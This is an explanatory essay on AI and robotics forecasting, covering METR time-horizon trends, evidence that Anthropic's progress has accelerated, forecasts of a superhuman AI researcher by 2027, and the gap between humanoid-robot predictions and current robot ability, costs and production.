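The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which imply a *k* of about 0.58. If the curve keeps its shape, the model's horizon at 95% is about two minutes. A company that can easily check results can use the 50% figure, but one that wants to delegate work without checking it has to use the 95% figure.

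In the 2025 paper, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours in late 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the latest value, 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. That model's horizon at 80% success was about four hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

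The growth has been roughly exponential, so analysts describe it by its doubling time. The 2025 paper put this at about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set and found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 (METR, 2026). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) states that capabilities double roughly every four months. This report on the automation of AI research comes from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

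A doubling time turns into a date as follows. If the horizon today is *H* and it doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). Setting this equal to a target *T* and solving for *t* gives the waiting time:

*t* = *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*).

A work-month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 16 hours takes log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings, and a work-year takes about 7.

| Doubling time | Wait for a work-month (167 hours) | Wait for a work-year (2,004 hours) |
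|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 28 months |
| 207 days (just under 7 months) | 23 months | 47 months |

A projection from early 2026, when Anthropic had Mythos Preview, puts the work-month target around the turn of 2027 at the fastest rate and in early 2028 at the slowest. People who accept the same measurements and formula can therefore differ by a year about the nearer target and by more than two years about the further one, depending only on which past period they think is typical.

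The current time horizon is also uncertain. Even with METR's larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or longer, the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. If the true horizon were that long, it would be 1.2 doublings further along, and at four months per doubling every projected date would come almost five months sooner.

A harder problem is that METR's tasks are now almost too easy to measure the best models. METR can bracket a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that when Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, nobody could say how much better it was than its predecessors, or whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. According to Metavert,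 METR's data file held no horizons for newer frontier models as of 6 October 2026. The series therefore stops just before the period in which forecasters claim that AI began to speed up its own development.

### Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single number, so the limits of any one test affect it less. Analysts can use it to compare an old model with a new one even if the two were tested on few of the same benchmarks. A point on the index has no natural meaning, but Naam gives a rule of thumb: among the models METR measured, a gain of about five points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, a doubling time of four months corresponds to a gain of 15 points a year.

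The relationship between index points and time horizons also lets people estimate horizons that METR can't measure. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful models of late 2026 can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon well beyond the range where anyone has checked.

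In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. Its staff fitted straight lines and upward-bending curves to each of four capability metrics, then compared how well each fit predicted data not used to produce it. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, the kind whose promise Pachocki glimpsed in 2023.

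That explanation supports a faster trend, but not necessarily one that keeps accelerating. An invention such as reasoning can raise the rate of progress once, after which progress continues at the new, constant rate. AI that does AI research would keep raising the rate as it improved.

A change in who is leading can also look like acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth speeds up. Capability records could do the same when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower leader, because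 the record then starts to rise at the new leader's rate. To rule this out, an analyst has to look at a single company over time.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, counts of code, and figures on computing power, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main conclusions at length.

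METR believes that Anthropic is likely improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

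The result depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that without these models, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress before and after it was at the old speed, but he thinks that argument fails once they are included.

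The comparison also depends on whether the earlier period was typical. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, and Naam adds that much of the later gain was Anthropic catching up with its rivals. If the company's normal growth rate were 25% higher than its 2023–2025 rate, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5, which is still an acceleration.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train the models, was not responsible. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stresses how uncertain that number is, and it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Possible causes besides AI include more researchers and better data. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth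 in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding and METR's can both be right, since spending covers more than training runs, but AI's share would then probably be below 80%.

Most of the public, direct evidence that AI speeds up researchers is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these answers very little weight because employees put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had raised similar objections, criticising the sample size, wording and interpretation of an earlier staff survey.

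Earlier measurements give good reason for this caution. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source programmers took 19% *longer* on tasks when they used AI. In a later round, which METR (2026) published in February, returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. The true gain could have been much larger, since the experiment tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helps most.

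The volume of code also suggests that progress is accelerating. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's total output under every model he tried, assuming each line is as good as before and no wordier (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the calculation should start from a fourfold increase.

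A twelvefold gain for individuals can be consistent with a twofold gain for the company, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and making people faster does not add computing power. Economists often model this by letting output grow in proportion to labour raised to a power *a* below one. With *a* = 0.3, twelve times the effective labour gives 12^0.3 ≈ 2.1 times the progress. With *a* = 0.5, it gives about 3.5 times, which is above METR's range. Nobody outside the laboratories knows *a* well, so the staff estimates can neither confirm nor refute METR's figure.

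Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. Naam considers the redactions irresponsible. Mowshowitz would also have liked fewer, but he prefers a redacted report to none and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

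Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Its team did not expect to find substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so wishful thinking probably does not explain the result. METR also compared a risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That finding does not fit the suspicion that Anthropic exaggerates its progress to impress investors. However, METR depends on companies for access, and its team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

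### From twice as fast to a date in 2027

The AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described an intelligence explosion in 2027, had already been looking for a better basis for its forecasts than time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) said it was unclear which horizon would be enough to automate coding at an AI company, or whether any finite horizon would. It preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

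Their simple version of this method works like the waiting-time formula, but the quantity that doubles is the uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means no help. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20, at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The wait is 5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months, which gives May 2028. But nobody has measured the present uplift well, and other values for it give dates two and a half years apart. If it was 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait is 44 months and the date is spring 2030. If it was 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey in April, the date is September 2027.

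*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) starts from a new figure in METR's report and estimates that AI alone is now making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This fits METR's finding that the pace of progress has doubled, with AI accounting for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. The estimate is uncertain because METR's speedup figure is uncertain. The same calculation gives 1.2 with METR's lower value of 1.3, and 2.4 with a value of 3.

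The estimate surprised them, because even the most aggressive version of their computer model, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up this large by November 2026 less than a 4% chance. The estimate put actual progress five months ahead of their original scenario. They also stress that speeding up progress 1.7 times is a much bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive. In the labour model above, with *a* = 0.3, researchers would have to be almost six times as productive to speed up progress that much.

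They then asked when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 | Recent growth continues but does not speed up |
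| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 | The reports are roughly right |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI does | Late 2027 | The company's ratings are right and the trend holds |
| Extend the extra speed-up gained per point of Epoch's index | July or December 2027 | Each point goes on adding more speed than the last |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Improvements in software can drive an explosion without more hardware |
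| AI Futures' full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) | The model is sound and METR's figure is right |

In the last method, the group runs the model many times with different settings, discards every run in which AI's contribution in November 2026 differs from METR's estimate, and checks when the remaining runs reach the milestone. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later because the remaining runs had less steep growth.

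This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but very few of the original runs matched the new figure. If the model assigned the actual outcome a probability of less than one in 25, its structure may be wrong as well as its settings, in which case the matching runs may match by accident. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but could not reach strong conclusions.

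The agreement among the other methods is also weaker than it appears in the table. Several of them use Anthropic's figures about itself, and two depend directly on staff surveys of the kind that METR distrusts. If those figures are too high, several rows will be wrong in the same direction.

The forecasters all now think that the superhuman researcher will probably arrive during 2027, provided that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will follow before 2028. In August, Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could replace only programmers was January 2030, and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029. They name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change, so experienced forecasters moved their estimates by years largely on evidence that outsiders mostly can't read. They also call for an industry-wide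 pause.

### How strongly progress feeds on itself

None of these dates follows from a doubled pace alone. A constant doubled pace would bring each milestone closer, but progress wouldn't keep accelerating. The forecasts for the end of 2027 and beyond also depend on recursive self-improvement to keep raising the pace.

The strength of this feedback depends on two quantities. If each doubling of the time horizon makes research *g* times as fast, and each new doubling takes *e* times as much work as the one before because the easier ideas have already been found, then each doubling takes *e*/*g* times as long as the previous one. Progress keeps accelerating if this ratio is below one, but if it is above one, progress slows even while AI does more and more of the research.

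Starting again from 16 hours, with four months for the first doubling, AI would reach a work-month in about 10.5 months if the ratio is 0.8, 13.5 with no feedback, and 17 if the ratio is 1.2. A person watching only that milestone would struggle to tell the three cases apart. Reaching a work-year would take about 16 months at a ratio of 0.8, 28 with no feedback, and 51 at a ratio of 1.2. At 0.8, the doublings shorten so quickly that any number of them would take less than 20 months in total. This is the arithmetic behind an intelligence explosion, although something physical would stop the process before that point.

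The later milestones therefore depend far more on the ratio than on today's pace, but the public evidence about the ratio is poor. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this because its view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Even without a hard limit, the ratio could still be a little above one, in which case each step would take longer.

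Human input is a bottleneck that outsiders can see. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for it. In such a session, doubling the model's speed halves only the other 20%, so the work finishes 10% sooner. Without the wait, the same session would finish five times as fast. The feedback loop can therefore stay weak while people supervise each step and become strong once they stop doing so.

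Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, though people still set the overall direction. METR's interviewees said that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. If so, most of the feedback that the 2027 forecasts depend on had not begun when METR finished its work, and the past year's data can't show how strong it will be.

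### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Almost all the evidence so far comes from benchmarks or from Anthropic. Naam tested the trend against records of AI agents doing real work for researchers at other companies. OpenAI published such records in September and extended them in November, and Google DeepMind released a similar chart with a new Gemini model. He calculates from these that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

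Estimates from Epoch's index and METR's curve come to several hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap was foreseeable, because METR times its tasks with generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Dividing by ten still leaves a three- or fourfold gap, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work. Benchmark tasks need clear success criteria so that a computer can grade them, but research questions often have no such criteria.

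How much this delays the forecasts depends on whether the real horizon grows as fast as the benchmark one. If it does, the 33-fold gap adds about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. That would move a forecast from 2027 to 2029 and leave the argument for haste largely intact. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly than the METR trend from June to October. Going from 16 minutes to a work-month takes 9.3 doublings, which is about three years at four months per doubling and more than nine years at a year per doubling.

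Google has published data for only one four-month period, which is short for judging a growth rate. The tasks may also have changed, since researchers are likely to give agents harder problems as they improve. The success rate can then stay flat while ability rises. Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests does not correct for this unless he also knows how difficulty changed from month to month.

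AI Futures' move away from time horizons in August partly answers him, although it came before he wrote. If nobody knows which horizon is enough to automate research, a short one can't show that automation is far off. The group cares about how much faster the work goes, and even an unreliable agent can speed it up. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its four-hour tasks, and a researcher needs 20 minutes to check each result. When the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The average task then takes 20 minutes plus half of four hours, or 2 hours 20 minutes, which is 1.7 times as fast as before. Such an agent would have an 80% horizon well below four hours.

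The reply depends on results being quick to check. If the researcher needs two hours to find out whether the result is right, the average task takes four hours again and the agent has saved no time. In mathematics and programming, where tests or formal proofs can check the results, a low success rate matters little. A judgement about which line of research to pursue may take months to check, and AI Futures expects a superhuman researcher to have that kind of research taste.

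Other defenders of short timelines cite revenue. Replying to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts, someone who appears to be an *AI 2027* author noted that the leading companies' revenue had exceeded the scenario's prediction. Customers who pay that much presumably find the systems useful. But a business can earn a lot from short tasks that people check themselves, so revenue is weak evidence that AI can run a research project.

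Naam's data and METR's report also concern different companies and different quantities. Agents at OpenAI may fail at most long tasks while Anthropic, with newer internal models and heavy supervision, moves twice as fast as it used to. The further claim that this supervision can soon end would conflict with Naam's findings, so his figures are more direct evidence against a handover in 2027 than against the present speed-up.

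METR thinks the best test would be a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI, according to The Decoder, but such experiments are hard to organise. In METR's own study of programmers, for example, people who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part, because they would have had to do some of the tasks without it.

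## Predictions about robots and the state of robotics

METR and Naam measured work that people do at a computer. Several well-known warnings are instead about physical work, mostly by humanoid robots, which have a roughly human shape so they can work in places built for people.

In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that people are not ready for humanoid robots in daily life. He gave no date and named no hazard, so nobody can score the claim. David Reger, the founder of Neura Robotics, was more specific. A Tom's Guide headline on 20 August 2026 quoted him as saying that "Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task" in "the next 2-5 years". That period ends in August 2031. If "take" means that robots actually do the work, and not just that they could, he will be wrong if even one physical task still needs a person then.

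Elon Musk has made the most detailed claims. He told the investor Ron Baron that a humanoid can work 168 hours a week without holidays or lunch breaks, so it should produce about five times as much as a person each week. He also said that 20 to 30 million humanoids could match the output of the US economy. *Он не уходит в отпуск, не ходит в туалет, не обедает* (2026), a Russian account of the interview, gives no deadline for this, but Musk has given dates for other predictions. In January he planned to sell Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, to ordinary buyers towards the end of 2027 if all went well, according to InfoCity's *Tesla Optimus humanoid robotları 2027-ci ildə hər kəs üçün satışa çıxarılacaq* (2026). In May he forecast at least 100 million humanoids worldwide within five years, as EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) reported. In September he told a G20 meeting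 that there would be well over a billion in ten years.

All three men have a commercial interest in robotics. Neura and Tesla build robots, and OpenAI employs roboticists and sells a language model, GPT-6 Astra, that can steer a robot arm. Musk has also missed deadlines before. In April 2025 he promised that thousands of robots would be working in Tesla's factories that year, but in July 2026 the company was still installing its first robot production lines, according to OKDiario's *Dentro de diez años, diría que habrá bastante más de 1.000 millones* (2026).

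### The arithmetic behind 20 to 30 million

At five workers each, 20 to 30 million robots equal 100 to 150 million workers. About 160 million people in the United States have jobs, so Musk's total is roughly right if the factor of five is correct. A full-time worker does about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a robot that worked at human speed and never stopped to charge would do the work of only 4.2 people. To do the work of five, it would also have to work about a fifth faster than a person.

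A robot that works *h* hours a week at *s* times human speed replaces (*h*/40) × *s* workers. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but that a robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day, or 140 a week.

| Assumption | Workers one robot replaces | Robots needed to replace 100 million workers |
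|---|---|---|
| 168 hours a week, a fifth faster than a person | 5 | 20 million |
| 140 hours, human speed | 3.5 | 29 million |
| 140 hours, a third of human speed | 1.2 | 86 million |
| 140 hours, a tenth of human speed | 0.35 | 286 million |

Long hours therefore make up for a robot being three times slower than a person, but not ten times slower. The table also leaves out botched work and the people who supervise and repair the machines. It depends, too, on the assumption that a robot can do any job at all, which is currently Musk's weakest.

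### Demonstrations and paid work

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by how well the best available robot, humanoid or not, could do them without a person controlling it.

| Stage | Tasks | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regular commercial use | Picking mixed items in a warehouse; inspecting cables and seabeds under water | Roboticists put warehouse reliability above 99% |
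| Pilot projects | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food | Paying customers, but only in small zones |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | One humanoid handled packages for an hour with a claimed 95% accuracy, at a quarter of human speed |
| Serious limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | One robot turned a key in a lock, five times slower than a person, but nobody showed it a new lock |
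| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | A robot positioned planks while a person did all the screwing |

Robots do best where small errors are harmless or the owner can arrange the surroundings. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The paid work robots do is still narrow, as laundry shows. Machines from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. Towels are all alike, though. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans.

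Progress has still surprised people who know the field. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges, such as turning a sock inside out or spreading peanut butter, and expected the hardest to remain unsolved for a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the count, in about three months. Holson told Scientific American (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*) that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away.

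But the robot succeeded in only 52% of its attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026). For the sock task alone, its trainers first steered the robot through 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. In January Holson released harder challenges, including hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, the newsletter reported no known solution to any of them.

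Videos of robots are poor evidence that they can do useful work. Some show robots controlled by a hidden person, as the Optimus robots that served drinks at a Tesla event in October 2024 apparently were. Others show skills that few employers need. In August 2026 a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree ran faster than Usain Bolt's record and then crashed into a wall. Jim Fan of the chip maker Nvidia calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, according to *Humanoid robots are coming*, an Economist article reprinted by Hindustan Times. A robot can rehearse a somersault millions of times in simulation, because the floor behaves much the same there as in reality. It then performs a memorised routine and falls when it meets an unexpected kerb.

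### Why physical skill lags behind language

Language models learn from text that people have already put online. Nobody has a comparable store of data on how hands move and what they feel, so companies have to produce it. The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* describes 53 Chinese centres where people guide robots through tasks such as pouring coffee. An hour of this costs 500 to 700 yuan, and an eight-hour shift at the coffee station yields about three useful hours. By one estimate, a robot would need 100 million training hours to do a wide variety of daily tasks.

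If all of those hours must be useful, collecting them would cost around 160 billion yuan, or $22 billion. Ten thousand robots working one shift a day would need about nine years to collect them, and a hundred thousand would need less than one year, which is why companies want to sell robots before the robots are very useful. Better learning methods could reduce the number of hours needed. In August, the company Generalist announced a model that it says can complete a new task after a single human demonstration.

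Robots also struggle with touch. A person can find a grain of sand with a fingertip, and no robot hand comes close to that sensitivity, according to the roboticist Ludovic Righetti. Touch sensors are expensive and delicate. Physical Intelligence instead puts a camera near the fingers so that its model can detect how far a knife bends as it presses on bread. Holson had expected several of his tasks to require a sense of force, and admits that he wildly underestimated cameras. Cameras are less useful inside a pocket or behind a cupboard.

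Small failure rates also compound over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job without a mistake 36% of the time. At 99% per step it does so 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, 98% of the time. A robot that can notice and repair its mistakes does better, but some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be repaired. Hardware adds failures that appear only with use. Agility Robotics found that some of its humanoids fell over when they crouched, because a circuit board had slowly flexed over thousands of footsteps until a cable came loose.

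Current robots fall furthest short of Musk's 168-hour week in endurance. An analyst cited by Understanding AI says the Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, can now carry a load for five to 15 minutes before it has to cool down for ten. At that rate, it could work between 56 and 101 hours a week, minus the time it spends charging.

Walking robots are also dangerous. A two-legged humanoid balances by constantly moving its motors, so an emergency switch that cuts the power could make it fall on somebody. Agility keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from staff. Another maker, 1X, has built a light, yielding robot for homes, but will not let families with young children join its test programme. The roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that the danger grows roughly with the cube of a robot's weight. Halving the weight would then cut the danger to an eighth, but a robot that light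 could not hold up an elderly person who stumbles.

### Language models as robot controllers

Much of this difficulty would matter less if a general-purpose model could operate a robot without special training. In older designs, a language model only planned the job. *Butter-Bench*, a 2025 test, calls the planner the "orchestrator" and leaves the movements to a separate "executor". GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can both plan the job and direct the movements, because it can state exactly where a gripper should go next.

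Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested Astra as a controller with no robot-specific training. In simulation it beat all 40 published entries on RoboDojo, a set of 42 tasks for two-armed robots. On real arms the researchers stopped after 33 recorded trials because Astra kept commanding unsafe movements that damaged the hardware. Its first place in simulation depended partly on the choice of tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* points out that Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but poorly on tasks that need precision. Another model might have won if the set had included a couple more tasks that need precision.

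These results are behind a striking recent statistic about robots. In November The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* argued that workable humanoids do not look far off. The Spanish version, published by Infobae as *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), gives a doubling time of two months, "by one measure", for the physical ability of language models connected to robots. That measure is very probably the one in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which found a doubling time of 53.9 days. Most of the researchers work at Robocurve, a group that tests AI models on robots.

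Leet and colleagues gave nine language models control of a real two-armed robot with three cameras. Each model tried six tasks 20 times and could make at most 40 movements per attempt. The tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting three objects in a safe. Models earned partial credit, such as 50% for putting two of the three objects in the safe. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of average score against release date, using only the models that had set a new record.

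The improvement from July to October was real and fast. The best models scored between 45% and 48%. The five strongest stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts, while the four weaker ones did so in at most a quarter. But the doubling time is weaker evidence about robots in general than it seems, because it comes from four months and six tasks, and an instance of Astra, one of the competitors, graded the attempts. Scores also can't exceed 100%, so a score of 48% can double only once more, which would take about eight weeks at this rate. After that, scores must level off even if the models keep improving. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling. The researchers also note that full completion was relatively rare and that the models were not yet precise or efficient enough for practical use.

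Some of the failures came from the test set-up rather than the models. In the original test, the nine models stood one bottle upright in six of 180 attempts and never managed two. Robocurve later let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that, in a test with three bottles, Astra went from succeeding in five of ten attempts to succeeding in all ten, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Each attempt still cost $12.72 in computing, or around $190 an hour, excluding the price of the robot.

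In tests from November, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, had nine of them write code for a simulated Unitree G1 robot while separate software kept it balanced. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts. All nine could navigate a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

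*Roboclock* (2026) tests tasks in which timing matters, such as reacting to an event. Astra completed 19% of them. The best specialised robot model completed 10.3%, even after training on demonstrations of such tasks. On 15 tasks left out of the training, one of the four trained models succeeded in 2% of attempts and the other three always failed. General models thus handle unfamiliar tasks better, but they are slow. Astra can pause for seconds before each movement, and it is far too large to run on board a robot.

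### Prices and production

The Economist's leader also mentions a 72% fall in humanoid prices in two years. The longer article in Hindustan Times shows that this figure describes one company, Unitree, whose average price fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. An average can fall because the same robot gets cheaper or because the company sells more small ones, and the figure does not separate the two. The trend over a longer period is clear enough. Righetti's laboratory paid around $1 million for a humanoid in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent machine now costs about $50,000.

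Estimates of sales depend on what people count as a humanoid. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan counted 36,000 for the first half of 2026, including small, wheeled and pre-programmed machines, but only 6,000 were full-size humanoids run by AI. Gândul's *Previziunile lui Elon Musk la reuniunea G20* puts worldwide shipments at 19,100, 97% of them by Chinese companies. According to the research firm Counterpoint, more than 60% of shipments in that half-year were for entertainment, data collection or research. The Economist reported in August that up to 70% of the humanoids made in China may have gone to the training centres, about four-fifths of which have state backing. Rising sales are therefore weak evidence that customers find humanoids useful.

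In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Extending that trend gives about 75 million in 2031, close to Musk's lower figure. They consider this extrapolation unreliable because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

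They also look at parts, the scarcest of which are precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. A humanoid in their model needs six of the planetary type, and the world makes about three million a year, which caps production at 500,000 robots a year even if no other industry gets any. Hands as complex as Tesla's could triple the demand for reducers and lower the cap to under 170,000. Makers can expand, since reducers are much easier to produce than computer chips. But a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

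Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become useful at the end of 2027, so that money is no obstacle. In that case, they think producing 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030 looks clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

Suppose humanoid output is 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and grows smoothly to 15 million a year by the end of 2030. If it keeps growing at that pace, factories will have made about 18 million humanoids by May 2031, less than a fifth of the 100 million Musk forecast. The 20 million that he says would begin to match the US economy is more plausible. If production reached 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then stayed level, the total would pass 20 million early in 2032. At 3 million a year, it would do so around the middle of 2036. Both dates assume that a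 humanoid can do most manual jobs by the end of 2027, and robots that build robots could bring them forward.

### Brooks and the case for a sudden jump

Brooks is the best-known critic of such forecasts. He began building humanoids at MIT in 1992 and founded companies that have put 55 million cleaning robots into homes and thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies into factories. He too has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for some jobs.

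Brooks's main argument is that people go wrong by applying the speed of one stage of a technology's development or deployment to another. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while publicity about it can spread within months. Mass adoption of a finished product takes another twenty years or more, and reshaping an economy takes over fifty. Self-driving cars are his example. He heard a talk about one on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and in 2026 the leading American service, Waymo, still operates in a limited number of cities with people on call to help.

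He has also listed twelve things that anyone who believes the humanoid companies' promises would have to accept. These include that the robots have done no practical work, that they cannot get up after a fall, that plans for homes rely on remote operators, and that adoption will be orders of magnitude faster than it was for mobile phones or the internet. One company head predicted that 10% of US households would have humanoids by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Denain and Rivière think the whole world could not plausibly make that many in a year by then.

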